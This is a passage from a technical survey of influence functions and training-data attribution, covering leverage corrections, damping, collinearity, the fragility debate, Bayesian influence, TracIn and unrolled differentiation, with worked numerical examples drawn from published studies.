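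Cook also applied the method to small changes in the explanatory variables, or in the variances of all the errors together, and looked for the combination of changes that moves the estimates most. In a regression of true on estimated sizes for 45 flocks of snow geese, the largest curvature was 14.37, compared with 2 for a simple random sample. The combination of weight changes that moved the estimates most mainly changed the weights of the large flocks, where the errors were also largest, and so drew attention to the assumption of equal variances.

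For someone who asks about deletion, however, the gap between 0.34 and 1 is an error of approximation.

### Keeping the divisor with one Newton step

For logistic regression, a single Newton step is a compromise between the derivative and a full refit. Newton's method replaces the loss with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current parameters, then moves to that quadratic's minimum. Here the step starts from the full-data fit and uses the loss without observation i. It therefore uses the curvature of the remaining data and keeps the term that the derivative drops. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, credit Daryl Pregibon with observing in 1981 that the result is remarkably accurate for single deletions.

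The formula closely resembles the one for least squares. If A is the Hessian of the summed loss and pᵢ is the fitted probability for observation i, its generalised leverage is

hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢ′A⁻¹xᵢ,

and the Newton step is the first-order estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ. An observation's leverage now depends on the fitted probability as well as on the inputs, and other things being equal it is highest when the model is undecided. In linear regression the loss is already quadratic, so one step lands exactly on the refitted coefficients.

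For ten coin tosses with five heads and five tails, the fitted log-odds of heads are 0. Deleting one tail raises them to 0.223, the logarithm of 5/4. The first-order estimate is 0.200. Each toss has a leverage of 0.1, so the Newton step gives 0.222.

With nine heads and one tail, the fitted log-odds of heads are 2.20. Deleting the tail leaves only heads, so the fitted log-odds become infinite. The first-order estimate is a rise of 1 and the Newton step gives 1.11, so the Newton step's divisor hardly helps. It corrects for the deleted example's share of the curvature, but not for how the curvature changes as the parameters move. Breheny warns in lecture notes on advanced regression that one-step approximations are usually good and avoid n separate refits, but can be far off when one point has very large influence.

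Standard statistical software kept the divisor 1 − h, where h is the observation's leverage. *Regression Diagnostics*, a manual page on logistic regression in SAS, gives a one-step estimate, with this divisor, of how deleting an observation changes the model's overall misfit. Machine learning adopted the plain derivative, which took less computation there. Koh and Liang's method solves one large system of equations for each query and then multiplies the solution by each training example's gradient. Computing leverage would require a separate solution for every training example.

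### As many parameters as examples

The average leverage is p/n, the number of coefficients divided by the number of observations. With a hundred observations per coefficient, it is 0.01, and the first-order estimate is usually almost right. With two observations per coefficient, it is 0.5, and a typical true effect is about twice the estimate. If there are as many coefficients as observations, every leverage is 1, so all the residuals and first-order estimates are zero, even though deleting any observation would leave one direction of the coefficients undetermined.

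Modern models often have more parameters than examples. A penalty on large parameters keeps the problem solvable and the leverages below 1, but if the penalty is weak, they stay close to 1. Suppose that each example has an input vector of length one at right angles to all the others, so that the model can learn nothing about it from the other examples. If the loss is half the sum of squared residuals plus λ/2 times the squared length of the coefficient vector, each leverage is 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.01, the model reproduces 99% of each observed value. Deleting an example reduces its prediction to zero, but the first-order estimate of that drop is only 1% of its actual size. The formula therefore understates the effect of deletion most for the examples that the model has memorised most completely.

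Rubinstein and Hopkins restore the missing factor. Their rescaled influence function estimates the effect of deleting each example alone with one Newton step, then sums these estimates to approximate the effect of deleting a set. They tested it on logistic regressions trained on the outputs of frozen models or, for email, on word counts.

| Data | Task | Features | Training examples | Features per example |
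|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sounds | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| CatDog | Images of cats or dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| AutoTruck | Images of cars or trucks | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| DogFish | Images of dogs or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film reviews | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |

On the first five data sets, they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, chosen at random, by similarity or by high estimated influence. They then refitted the model and compared the actual changes in test predictions, test loss and training loss with the estimates. They show the results in scatter plots and do not give average errors. In nearly every plot, the rescaled estimates lie close to the line of perfect prediction, while the ordinary ones underestimate the true effect. ESC-50,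 a data set of sounds, is a partial exception because the rescaled estimates are also inaccurate there.

Two further experiments support leverage as the explanation. On the film reviews, the two methods agreed when examples far outnumbered features, and the ordinary estimates worsened as Rubinstein and Hopkins shrank the training set. On the dog and fish images, the ordinary estimates were accurate with a strong penalty but not with a weak one, as one would expect if the penalty works by lowering the leverages.

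The paper's numerical comparison comes from theory, for least squares with random, normally distributed inputs and somewhat more examples than features. If k of n examples are deleted and there are d features, the error of the rescaled estimate is at most of order k²√d/n², and this guarantee holds for k up to roughly n/√d. For the ordinary estimate, the paper uses a bound from *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019), which revived Jaeckel's method as a substitute for the many refits of cross-validation. In the same setting, that bound is of order k²d⁴/n² and holds only for k up to about n/d². With 10,000 examples and 100 features, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first guarantee covers about 1,000 deletions and the second covers one. Both bounds are upper limits on the error, so the ordinary estimate may do much better in practice than its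 guarantee.

The rescaling also helps explain why influence functions often rank deletions well while understating their effects. The factor 1/(1 − h) exceeds 1 for any example with leverage. If it is about the same for every example, the estimates are too small but in the right order. When it varies, the order can be wrong too. On the cat and dog images, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the ordinary estimates did not rise consistently with the true effects, because the ratio of true to estimated effect differed between sets chosen in different ways.

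Uneven leverage matters most to someone looking for planted data. In one experiment, Rubinstein and Hopkins took a test image of a vehicle, gave it the wrong label and added it to the training set. The ordinary estimate understated how much removing this image would change the model's prediction on the same image, and the rescaled estimate came much closer. Like the point at x = 10, such an image pulls the model's fit towards itself, which shrinks the gradient that would have revealed its influence. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not claim that rescaling is a secure defence against deliberate poisoning.

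The amount of computation the correction needs depends on the model. In logistic regression, each leverage takes one multiplication by an inverse Hessian that the analyst already has, and the extra running time was negligible in Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiments. The shortcut extends to any model in which each example adds a low-rank term to the Hessian. A long text in a language model adds at least one term for each predicted token, so dividing by a single number no longer suffices. For very large networks, the analyst also has no exact inverse Hessian to multiply by. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested only logistic regression, so their results show how large the problem is in simple models with many parameters, but not how much the correction would help in a deep network.

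### Koh and Liang's own checks

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with actual deletions in 2017, mostly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images, picked a test image that it misclassified, and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on the loss for that image. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The setting was favourable, since there were seven images for every parameter and a penalty on large parameter values constrained the model further.

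A second test, on a linear support vector machine, shows that the first-order estimate can also be too large. This classifier's loss consists of two straight pieces joined at a corner, and an example past the corner no longer affects the fit. The curvature is zero on both pieces, so it does not show how close an example is to the corner. The estimates considerably overstated the effects of deletion. When Koh and Liang smoothed the corner in the influence calculation but kept the same trained parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes reached 0.95.

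Koh and Liang also applied the derivative to changes in the training inputs, as Cook had done for regression, by moving weight from an image to an altered copy of it. They used this to design alterations too small to see in a training set of 1,800 images of dogs and fish. Altering a single training image flipped the model's answer on 335 of 591 test images that it had classified correctly, and altering ten flipped all but one. This is strong evidence that the derivative points in a useful direction, but little evidence that the predicted sizes are right, because they retrained the model and recomputed the derivative after each of many small alterations. They noticed that the attack moved a training image in directions where the other images varied little, which amounts to giving it more leverage.

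Koh and Liang's test on a neural network became the main early evidence that influence functions work beyond convex models. They trained a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the MNIST training set. After 500,000 steps it had not converged, and the loss had negative curvature in some directions, so they added a damping constant of 0.01. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence, the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86. Like a rank correlation, it would be the same if every prediction were ten times too small.

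After removing an image, Koh and Liang trained the network for another 30,000 steps, starting from the parameters it had learned with that image included. This saved computation and kept the chance effects of a new random start out of the comparison. The starting point makes no difference for the logistic regression, which has a single minimum. But a network that starts from its old solution will probably stay near it, whereas one trained from scratch without the image might reach a very different solution.

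## When the loss has no single minimum

The influence function multiplies an example's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction. A linear regression nearly violates this condition when two of its input variables rise and fall together, which statisticians call collinearity.

### Collinearity

Suppose a taxi company charges for distance and time, and an analyst has three rides: 1 km in 2 minutes for 2 euros, 2 km in 4 minutes for 4 euros, and 3 km in 6.2 minutes for 6.10 euros. Prices of 1 euro per kilometre and 0.50 euros per minute fit all three exactly. If the last fare had been 6.00 euros, the exact fit would be 2 euros per kilometre and nothing per minute. If it had been 6.20 euros, the fit would be nothing per kilometre and 1 euro per minute. A ten-cent change in the last fare shifts both prices this much because only that ride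 has a different ratio of time to distance.

Most predictions hardly change. All three fits give 5 euros for a ride of 2.5 km in 5 minutes. They differ only on rides unlike those in the data, such as 1 km in 10 minutes of heavy traffic, for which they predict 6, 2 and 10 euros.

If the loss is half the sum of squared residuals, its curvature is about 72 in the steepest direction, where both prices rise. In the flattest direction, where the price per kilometre rises by about two cents for every cent the price per minute falls, the curvature is about 0.003. The steepest curvature is about 26,000 times the flattest.

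Belsley, Kuh and Welsch covered collinearity alongside influential observations in their 1980 book. They measured it with the condition number, which is the square root of this ratio after rescaling all the input columns to the same length. They associated values of 30 or more with moderate to strong dependence between variables. The taxi data have a condition number of 128.

The features that neural networks learn can be far more collinear. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, found a ratio above 100,000, without the square root, in the features of ResNet-18, an image classifier. They calculated how far attribution scores could move if the training data shifted slightly. They could not guarantee the order of any pair of training examples when they measured the shift by ordinary distance. They could guarantee it for 68.7% of pairs when they used a distance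 that allows only small shifts in directions where the features vary little. The first result concerns the worst possible shift, so it doesn't show that the rankings do change. The second depends on ruling out the shifts that would change the scores most.

### What the derivation needs and what a network provides

Deriving the influence function requires the training loss to have zero gradient and positive curvature in every direction at the trained parameters. The loss does not have to be convex everywhere, and *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) calls the belief that it does a common misconception. If the loss has several minima and rises in every direction from each, the formula correctly describes how the minimum that training found moves, but it does not predict which minimum a new training run would reach.

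Deep networks usually fail both requirements. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that developers often stop training early, which leaves a nonzero gradient and often a Hessian with zero or negative eigenvalues.

Flat directions are the most common departure from a single minimum. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses them to move from a trained network to others with different weights but nearly the same outputs. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, investigated where flat directions come from. They trained a network with 410,880 parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after rescaling the images so that 100 input directions dominated. They found that a linear version of this network with the same weights had substantial curvature in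 only 900 directions.

Of the remaining 409,980 directions, 383,232 leave the linear network's output unchanged for every possible input. The fare model with w replaced by u × v has one such direction, since doubling u and halving v changes no prediction. The network's other 26,748 directions change its output only for inputs that differ from the training images in ways those images hardly differ from each other. These directions correspond to collinearity, and they matter for unusual queries just as the taxi prices matter for a ride in heavy traffic.

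A parameter direction that never changes the output doesn't distort an influence score, because no example has a gradient along it. But the real network's nonlinear steps mean that most of these directions do change the output slightly. The curvature along them is then slightly above zero and the gradients can be nonzero too, so dividing a gradient by the curvature may produce a large and unreliable number.

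Negative curvature also appears in very large models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports very large negative curvature in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. The calculation ran for only ten iterations on short Wikipedia passages, and OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. A model need not be at a minimum of the loss on text it was not trained to fit, so this is weak evidence about the curvature of its training loss.

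### Damping in one direction

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant to the curvature in every direction. Suppose deleting an example leaves a push of 0.001 along one direction. The estimated shift is that push divided by the curvature.

| Curvature | Shift without damping | Shift with damping of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.091 |
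| 0 | Undefined | 0.1 |
| −0.001 | −1 | 0.111 |

Damping of 0.01 hardly affects the estimated shift in a direction with a curvature of 1. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, it raises the divisor from 0.001 to 0.011, so the estimated shift becomes 11 times smaller.

With a curvature of −0.001 and no damping, the estimate has the wrong sign. The formula solves for the point where the slope is zero, which in this direction is a maximum of the loss. A push to the right moves that maximum to the left, but training would move the parameter to the right. Damping of 0.01 restores the correct sign. Damping only slightly above 0.001 would make the estimate worse by inflating it. At 0.0011, the estimated shift is 10.

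Damping also changes what the score estimates. Adding λ to the curvature is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss of λ/2 times the squared distance from the trained parameters. The score then describes a model that adjusts to the deletion while the penalty pulls it back towards its old parameters. If λ is much larger than all the curvatures, the damped inverse Hessian is almost the same in every direction, and the score ranks examples as gradient similarity does.

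No general rule gives the right damping constant. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which measures influence at successive points in the training of a small network, repeats the calculation with several constants.

### The Gauss–Newton substitute

Researchers often replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which cannot have negative curvature if the loss is convex in the model's outputs. Squared error and the usual language-model loss both meet this condition.

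The Hessian is the sum of two parts. The first combines the curvature of the loss in the outputs with the rate at which the outputs respond to the parameters. The second multiplies the slope of the loss in the outputs by the curvature of the outputs in the parameters. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first part:

G = (1/n) Σ Jᵢ′CᵢJᵢ,

where Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the outputs for example i with respect to the parameters, and Cᵢ is the curvature of the loss in those outputs.

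In linear regression, the outputs are linear in the coefficients, so the second part is zero and G is the exact Hessian. Using G for a network means treating it as a linear regression around its current parameters, with each example's output derivatives in place of its inputs.

In the fare model with parameters u and v, at u = v = 0.5, early in training, the true curvature is −7.25 in the direction that raises both parameters equally, while the Gauss–Newton value is 2.5. In the direction that raises u and lowers v, the true curvature is 9.75 and the Gauss–Newton value is 0. At the minimum u = 1, v = 2.2, the two matrices are identical because the second part is zero there.

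The example also shows why the Gauss–Newton matrix still needs damping. The matrix removes negative curvature but keeps flat directions, such as the one at the minimum that leaves u × v unchanged.

### Five sources of disagreement with retraining

Bae and colleagues measured how much each of these departures contributes to the difference between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining. For each network, they deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. They then moved from full retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at each.

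1. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random start and continuing from the trained network, both without the example.
2. The proximity gap comes from adding the penalty that damping implies.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with one that the trained network already minimises. This prevents further training from improving the fit to the other examples.
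4. The linearization error comes from replacing the network's response to the deletion with its straight-line approximation.
5. The solver error comes from solving the resulting system of equations only approximately.

Each difference is the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. The outputs have different scales in different models, so the values can be compared only within a row.

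| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
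| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer language model, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In all the neural networks, the warm-start and non-convergence gaps are far larger than the linearization and solver errors, so the calculation itself is a small part of the problem. The language model has the largest calculation errors relative to its other gaps, so this result may not hold for modern language models.

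The small linearization errors are compatible with the failures of the straight-line estimate at high leverage. Bae and colleagues measured the error after adding the proximity penalty, which keeps the parameters close to where they started, and they chose the deleted examples at random. The error rose sharply when they deleted groups making up a larger share of the data.

In further tests on digit images, increasing weight decay, which penalizes large parameters during training, reduced all five differences. Stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. A higher damping constant can therefore make the calculation more accurate while moving the quantity it estimates further from the result of retraining.

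### The question the scores answer

Bae and colleagues call this target the proximal Bregman response function. It is the parameter setting θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n)L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

Here θₛ is the trained network's parameters, f(θ, xᵢ) is the output for training input i, and z is the example to be deleted.

The first term penalises changes in the network's outputs on the training data. D is a Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new output minus the straight-line prediction of that loss from the old output. For squared error, it is the squared difference between the two outputs. In the original taxi example, the model predicts 2.20 euros for a ride that cost 3 euros. Raising the prediction to 2.50 would reduce the squared error from 0.64 to 0.25, but it would raise D from 0 to 0.09. Because D is zero when the outputs don't change, the trained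 network minimises the first term even if the developers stopped training early.

The second term is the negative of the deleted example's loss, so minimising the sum pushes the network to fit that example worse. The third keeps the parameters close to their trained values. The result is a trained network that has partly unlearned one example and otherwise changed as little as possible, whereas leave-one-out retraining produces a network that was never trained on the example.

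Influence scores match this target much better than they match retraining. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared the estimated changes in test loss with the changes produced by three procedures. The rank correlations were between −0.08 and 0.12 for retraining from scratch, between −0.51 and 0.58 for continued training without the example, and between 0.52 and 0.99 for the proximal Bregman response function. The individual correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few deletions, but the difference between the procedures is clear.

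Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks accurately estimate a different quantity from the usual one, which on one reading rescues the method. When training continues without an example, much of the change comes from fitting the other examples better, not from the deletion. To remove that effect, the researchers continued training both with and without the example and subtracted the results. On four data sets, the scores' rank correlation with this difference was between 0.52 and 0.75, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for ordinary continued training. The scores therefore carry some information about the effect of a real deletion, at least when training resumes from the finished network.

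The scores also remain useful for finding faulty data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the images in a digit data set, then ranked the images by how strongly each affected the network's loss on that same image. Using the proximal Bregman response function, they found more than 80% of the wrong labels by checking the top 20% of images. Influence scores gave similar results.

The other reading is that the result is no longer about retraining. The new target has the same starting point, frozen predictions and damping as the influence calculation, so close agreement confirms the calculation but not its relevance to retraining. The target also changes with the damping constant, which researchers usually choose for numerical reasons. Someone deciding which career exchanges to drop before the next fine-tuning run needs to know what that run will produce. For this purpose, the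 second reading is more persuasive, and the scores need a separate check against retraining.

### The fragility dispute

Bae and colleagues were responding to an earlier, more pessimistic result in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). Basu and colleagues began with the Iris data, 150 flowers of three species, because the networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They tested the training examples with the largest estimated influence on the test flower that the network fitted worst.

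With weight decay, the rank correlation between the estimates and retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation was 0.508 after damping of 0.001. Widening the network's single hidden layer from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also reduced it, which Basu and colleagues partly attributed to higher curvature in deeper networks.

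On handwritten digits, the rank correlation for the worst-fitted test image was 0.87 for a small convolutional network but only 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. The pattern was less regular on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it, so weight decay did not help in every case. Correlations also varied across test images, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small digit network.

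The retraining results were themselves unreliable at larger scale. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million images, the correlations were below 0.15. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes through all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of this size can easily hide the effect of removing one image. It is an example of what Bae and colleagues later called the non-convergence gap.

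Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) questioned these checks in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They suggested that the earlier trends might have come from too few repetitions. But they confirmed that regularization such as weight decay made the estimates more accurate on Iris.

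They also objected to rank correlation as a measure, because it was about 0.85 in two of their experiments, but the estimated and actual changes followed the same pattern in only one of them. Their other objection was to retraining from the finished network. The test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on handwritten digits, which suggested that the network had left its original minimum. If so, the comparison no longer tested the local change that the formula estimates.

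The reply weakens the claim about width and depth more than the general finding. Epifano and colleagues computed influence for the last layer only, and in the Iris experiment they retrained only that layer, so their test hardly involved the curvature of the rest of the network. On larger data sets, they too found that the correlations fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. They concluded that flawed checks cannot show that influence functions are inaccurate, but such checks cannot show that they are accurate either. Bae and colleagues had meanwhile found no strong relationship between depth and the five differences, which agrees with Epifano and colleagues. They also agreed with Basu and colleagues that weight decay helps.

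### Replacing the inverse Hessian with sampled parameters

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer approach that avoids inverting the Hessian. It samples many parameter settings near the trained network and records how the losses on the training examples and the query vary together. If settings that fit a training example badly also tend to fit the query badly, the method treats the example as helpful to the query.

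More precisely, they give each parameter setting w a probability proportional to

exp(−Σ βᵢℓᵢ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i, βᵢ is its weight, and w* is the trained network. Settings with a low training loss are more likely, and γ keeps the samples close to w*. All the weights start at 1.

Raising βᵢ slightly makes settings with a high loss on example i less likely. Differentiating the average value of a query φ with respect to βᵢ, and allowing for the fact that the probabilities must still add up to 1, gives

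−(E[φℓᵢ] − E[φ]E[ℓᵢ]) = −Cov(φ, ℓᵢ).

The Bayesian influence of an example is therefore minus the covariance between its loss and the query. This covariance is well defined even when the Hessian is singular, and it does not require the network to have reached a minimum.

When the loss is close to quadratic around a minimum, the samples are approximately Gaussian with covariance matrix (H + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the summed training loss and I is the identity matrix. The leading term of the Bayesian score is then −∇φ′(H + γI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, which is the ordinary influence function with damping γ. The full score also includes the effects of curvature in the query and the example, which the ordinary formula leaves out.

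The method therefore still has the problem of choosing a damping constant, though in another form. Kreer and colleagues also adjust the weight of the training loss relative to γ. If the loss were quadratic, the settings in their two retraining tests would be equivalent to adding 50 and 62.5 to the curvature of the average loss, whereas Koh and Liang added 0.01. In directions where the curvature is much less than 50, the shape of the loss would hardly affect the score.

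The method draws samples by starting from the trained network and taking repeated small steps. Each step combines the training gradient, a pull back towards w* and random noise. The method records the losses on the training examples and queries at every step, then computes the covariances from these records.

They tested the scores on an image classifier with about two million parameters. They retrained it 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the actual losses on test images with those predicted by adding up the scores. The Bayesian scores performed about as well as EK-FAC, a factored approximation of the curvature, and both beat gradient similarity. The Bayesian scores did slightly better with smaller training sets and slightly worse with larger ones. EK-FAC was about five times faster.

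The results were worse for a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia passages. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for gradient similarity and 0.110 for the Bayesian scores, even after a wide search for good settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of sampling a language model's parameters, and expect better samplers to close the gap.

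On the largest model in their speed comparison, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, whose initial fitting stage takes a long time for large models. The comparison used only 400 training passages and 18 queries, and more queries would narrow the gap because EK-FAC fits the curvature only once. Retraining a model of this size would have taken too much compute, so there is no evidence at this scale that the method's scores predict the results of retraining. In their ICLR 2026 presentation, Kreer and colleagues listed two of the method's limitations as the need to choose sampling settings and its current scale of about three billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

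## Training order, random seeds and the time an example is seen

Least squares gives the same coefficients regardless of the order of the observations. A neural network's parameters also depend on their initial values, the order of the data and when training stops, so "the model without this example" can mean several models.

Two training steps on the taxi fares show this. Training starts at w = 2 and takes one gradient step on each ride, with a step size of 0.1. If the short ride comes first, its slope of −2 moves w to 2.2, and the long ride then moves w back to 2.04. If the long ride comes first, its slope is zero, so only the short ride changes w, which ends at 2.2. Without the short ride, w stays at 2. Removing the short ride therefore lowers the predicted fare for a 10 km trip by 0.40 euros if it came first and by 2 euros if it came second.

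### Versions of the leave-one-out effect

One version fixes every random choice, including the seed and data order, and sets the removed example's weight to zero, so only the data can change the result. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call this single-model attribution because it concerns one particular model.

Fixing the seed alone doesn't keep the rest of training the same when an example is removed. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out that when batches have a fixed size, deleting one example can change the step at which the model sees each of the others. Setting the example's weight in the loss to zero leaves the batches intact, but they note that a tiny difference can still grow until training reaches a different region of parameter space.

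A second version averages over seeds. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the expected leave-one-out effect, which is the query's average value over many runs without the example minus its average value over many runs with it. This suits a developer choosing data for the next run, whereas someone investigating a model already in use would want the single-model version.

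A third version removes the example at only one step or stage of training, which shows how much its effect depends on when it appears.

Accounting for training order, random seeds and the time an example is seen requires access to the training process. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) consider the common case in which an investigator has only the finished model. They propose further training, with suitable adjustment and averaging, as the standard for judging attribution scores in this case. Further training measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, which may differ from the example's effect in the original run.

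### How many runs one deletion needs

Seed noise can hide the effect of one example. In a hypothetical case, removing the example changes the loss by 0.001, and the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. With n independent runs in each arm (with and without the example), the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.02 × √(2/n). With 3,200 runs per arm, the standard error is 0.0005, so the estimate would typically be only two standard errors from zero. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the effect would take 80,000 runs per arm.

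Using the same seeds in both arms reduces the number of runs needed if paired runs stay similar. If their losses have a correlation of 0.9, 320 pairs give the same precision as 3,200 independent runs per arm. Sharing seeds has no benefit if the paired runs diverge until their losses are uncorrelated.

Bae, Lin and colleagues found that when they removed only one example, the agreement between scores and retraining dropped sharply for every method. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute such failures to noise. In their test, predicted and actual results had almost no correlation for individual models, but the averages over many seeds correlated closely. A near-zero correlation from a few retraining runs is therefore weak evidence against a method.

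### TracIn and the steps that follow

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which measures how the loss on a test input changes each time training uses a given example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as dividing the total change in test loss, from random initialization to the final model, among the training examples.

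A step on example z, with step size η, lowers the test loss by approximately η times the dot product of the two gradients. The ideal version of TracIn adds up the changes at every step that uses z. It requires plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call unrealistic because such training would be far too slow. The practical version uses a few saved checkpoints:

Σ ηₖ∇f(θₖ)′∇L(z, θₖ),

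where θₖ contains the parameters at checkpoint k, ηₖ is the step size there and f is the test loss. A positive score here marks a helpful example. The calculation needs no Hessian, and with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much work as gradient similarity on the final model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that relying on selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

Even if TracIn used every step, it would have a more basic problem. It divides up the run that took place, which is different from predicting a run without one of the examples. In the taxi run that starts with the short ride, that ride's step raises the predicted 10 km fare by 2 euros and the long ride's step lowers it by 1.60 euros, which adds up to the actual rise of 0.40 euros. But removing the short ride lowers the final predicted fare by only 0.40 euros, because the prediction for the long ride would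 then already be correct and its step would change nothing.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, derived the missing term. Let rₜ be the rate at which the parameters at step t change with the example's weight. For plain gradient descent,

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ)rₜ − ηₜgₜ,

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss and gₜ is the example's contribution to the batch gradient, or zero if the batch does not include it. TracIn keeps only the last term. The first term describes how each later step changes the shift that the example has already caused. In the taxi run, the long ride's loss has a curvature of 8, so its step multiplies the earlier shift by 1 − 0.1 × 8, or 0.2. This reduces the 2 euros to the correct 0.40.

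Bae, Lin and colleagues tested how well TracIn agrees with retraining on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images. They used the linear datamodelling score, which is the rank correlation between the summed attribution scores of many random subsets of the data and the results of retraining on those subsets. TracIn scored 0.20, and averaging its attribution scores over several trained models raised this only to 0.21.

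### Influence that fades

Schioppa and colleagues examined five assumptions behind influence methods: that the loss is convex, that its Hessian is safe to invert, that the training path does not matter, that the effects of separate training steps add up (as in TracIn), and that a small change in an example's weight produces a proportionally small change in the final parameters.

The paper addresses all but the last of these problems. The influence formula works without a convex loss as long as the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues. Restricting the calculation to the directions with the largest curvature avoids unstable inversion of the Hessian. The formula for rₜ accounts for the training path and corrects the additive assumption.

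The assumption of a proportionally small change was harder to defend. They proved an upper bound on the distance between the original and reweighted runs that grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. To test this in practice, they gave 16 training examples extra weight in a BERT language model fine-tuned to classify sentences and in a ResNet image classifier. Even with the same batches and random choices, the parameters diverged exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

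They then tested how long influence scores stay accurate. From one checkpoint, they reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn, continued training, and compared the changes in loss on 16 test examples with scores calculated at that checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and also declined.

Schioppa and colleagues concluded that influence functions can predict only a limited number of further training steps, and that researchers should not judge them by retraining from scratch. Their experiment is good evidence that a score calculated at one moment becomes less accurate as training continues. It is weaker evidence against scores calculated over the whole training path, because it tested only scores that used the starting checkpoint.

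The scores were still useful for correcting mistakes. For each wrong prediction, Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the correct answer for the test input, and fine-tuned the model on them for at most 50 steps. They also tried fine-tuning on the 50 examples that most opposed the wrong prediction, without changing their labels. On BERT, both methods fixed far more mistakes than relabelling random examples that shared the wrong label. On the ResNet, relabelling the supporting examples improved the success rate by only 2% on average. Training on opposing examples did not work well there, since only 54% of them had the desired label.

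A successful repair shows that training on these examples now can change the prediction. That is enough for a developer fixing a mistake, but it does not establish that the same examples caused the mistake in the original run.

### SOURCE

Applying the formula for rₜ to a whole training run is called unrolled differentiation. It does not require the model to reach a minimum, but a straightforward calculation stores the parameters at every step. According to Bae, Lin and colleagues, by 2024 no one had done exact unrolled differentiation on a model with more than about 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, approximates it in five steps.

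1. Save several checkpoints during training and group them into segments. The main experiments used six checkpoints and three segments.
2. Estimate the average gradient and curvature in each segment, and treat them as constant within it. The curvature estimates use EK-FAC.
3. Calculate how far the example shifts the parameters during a segment.
4. Calculate how much of that shift survives the later segments.
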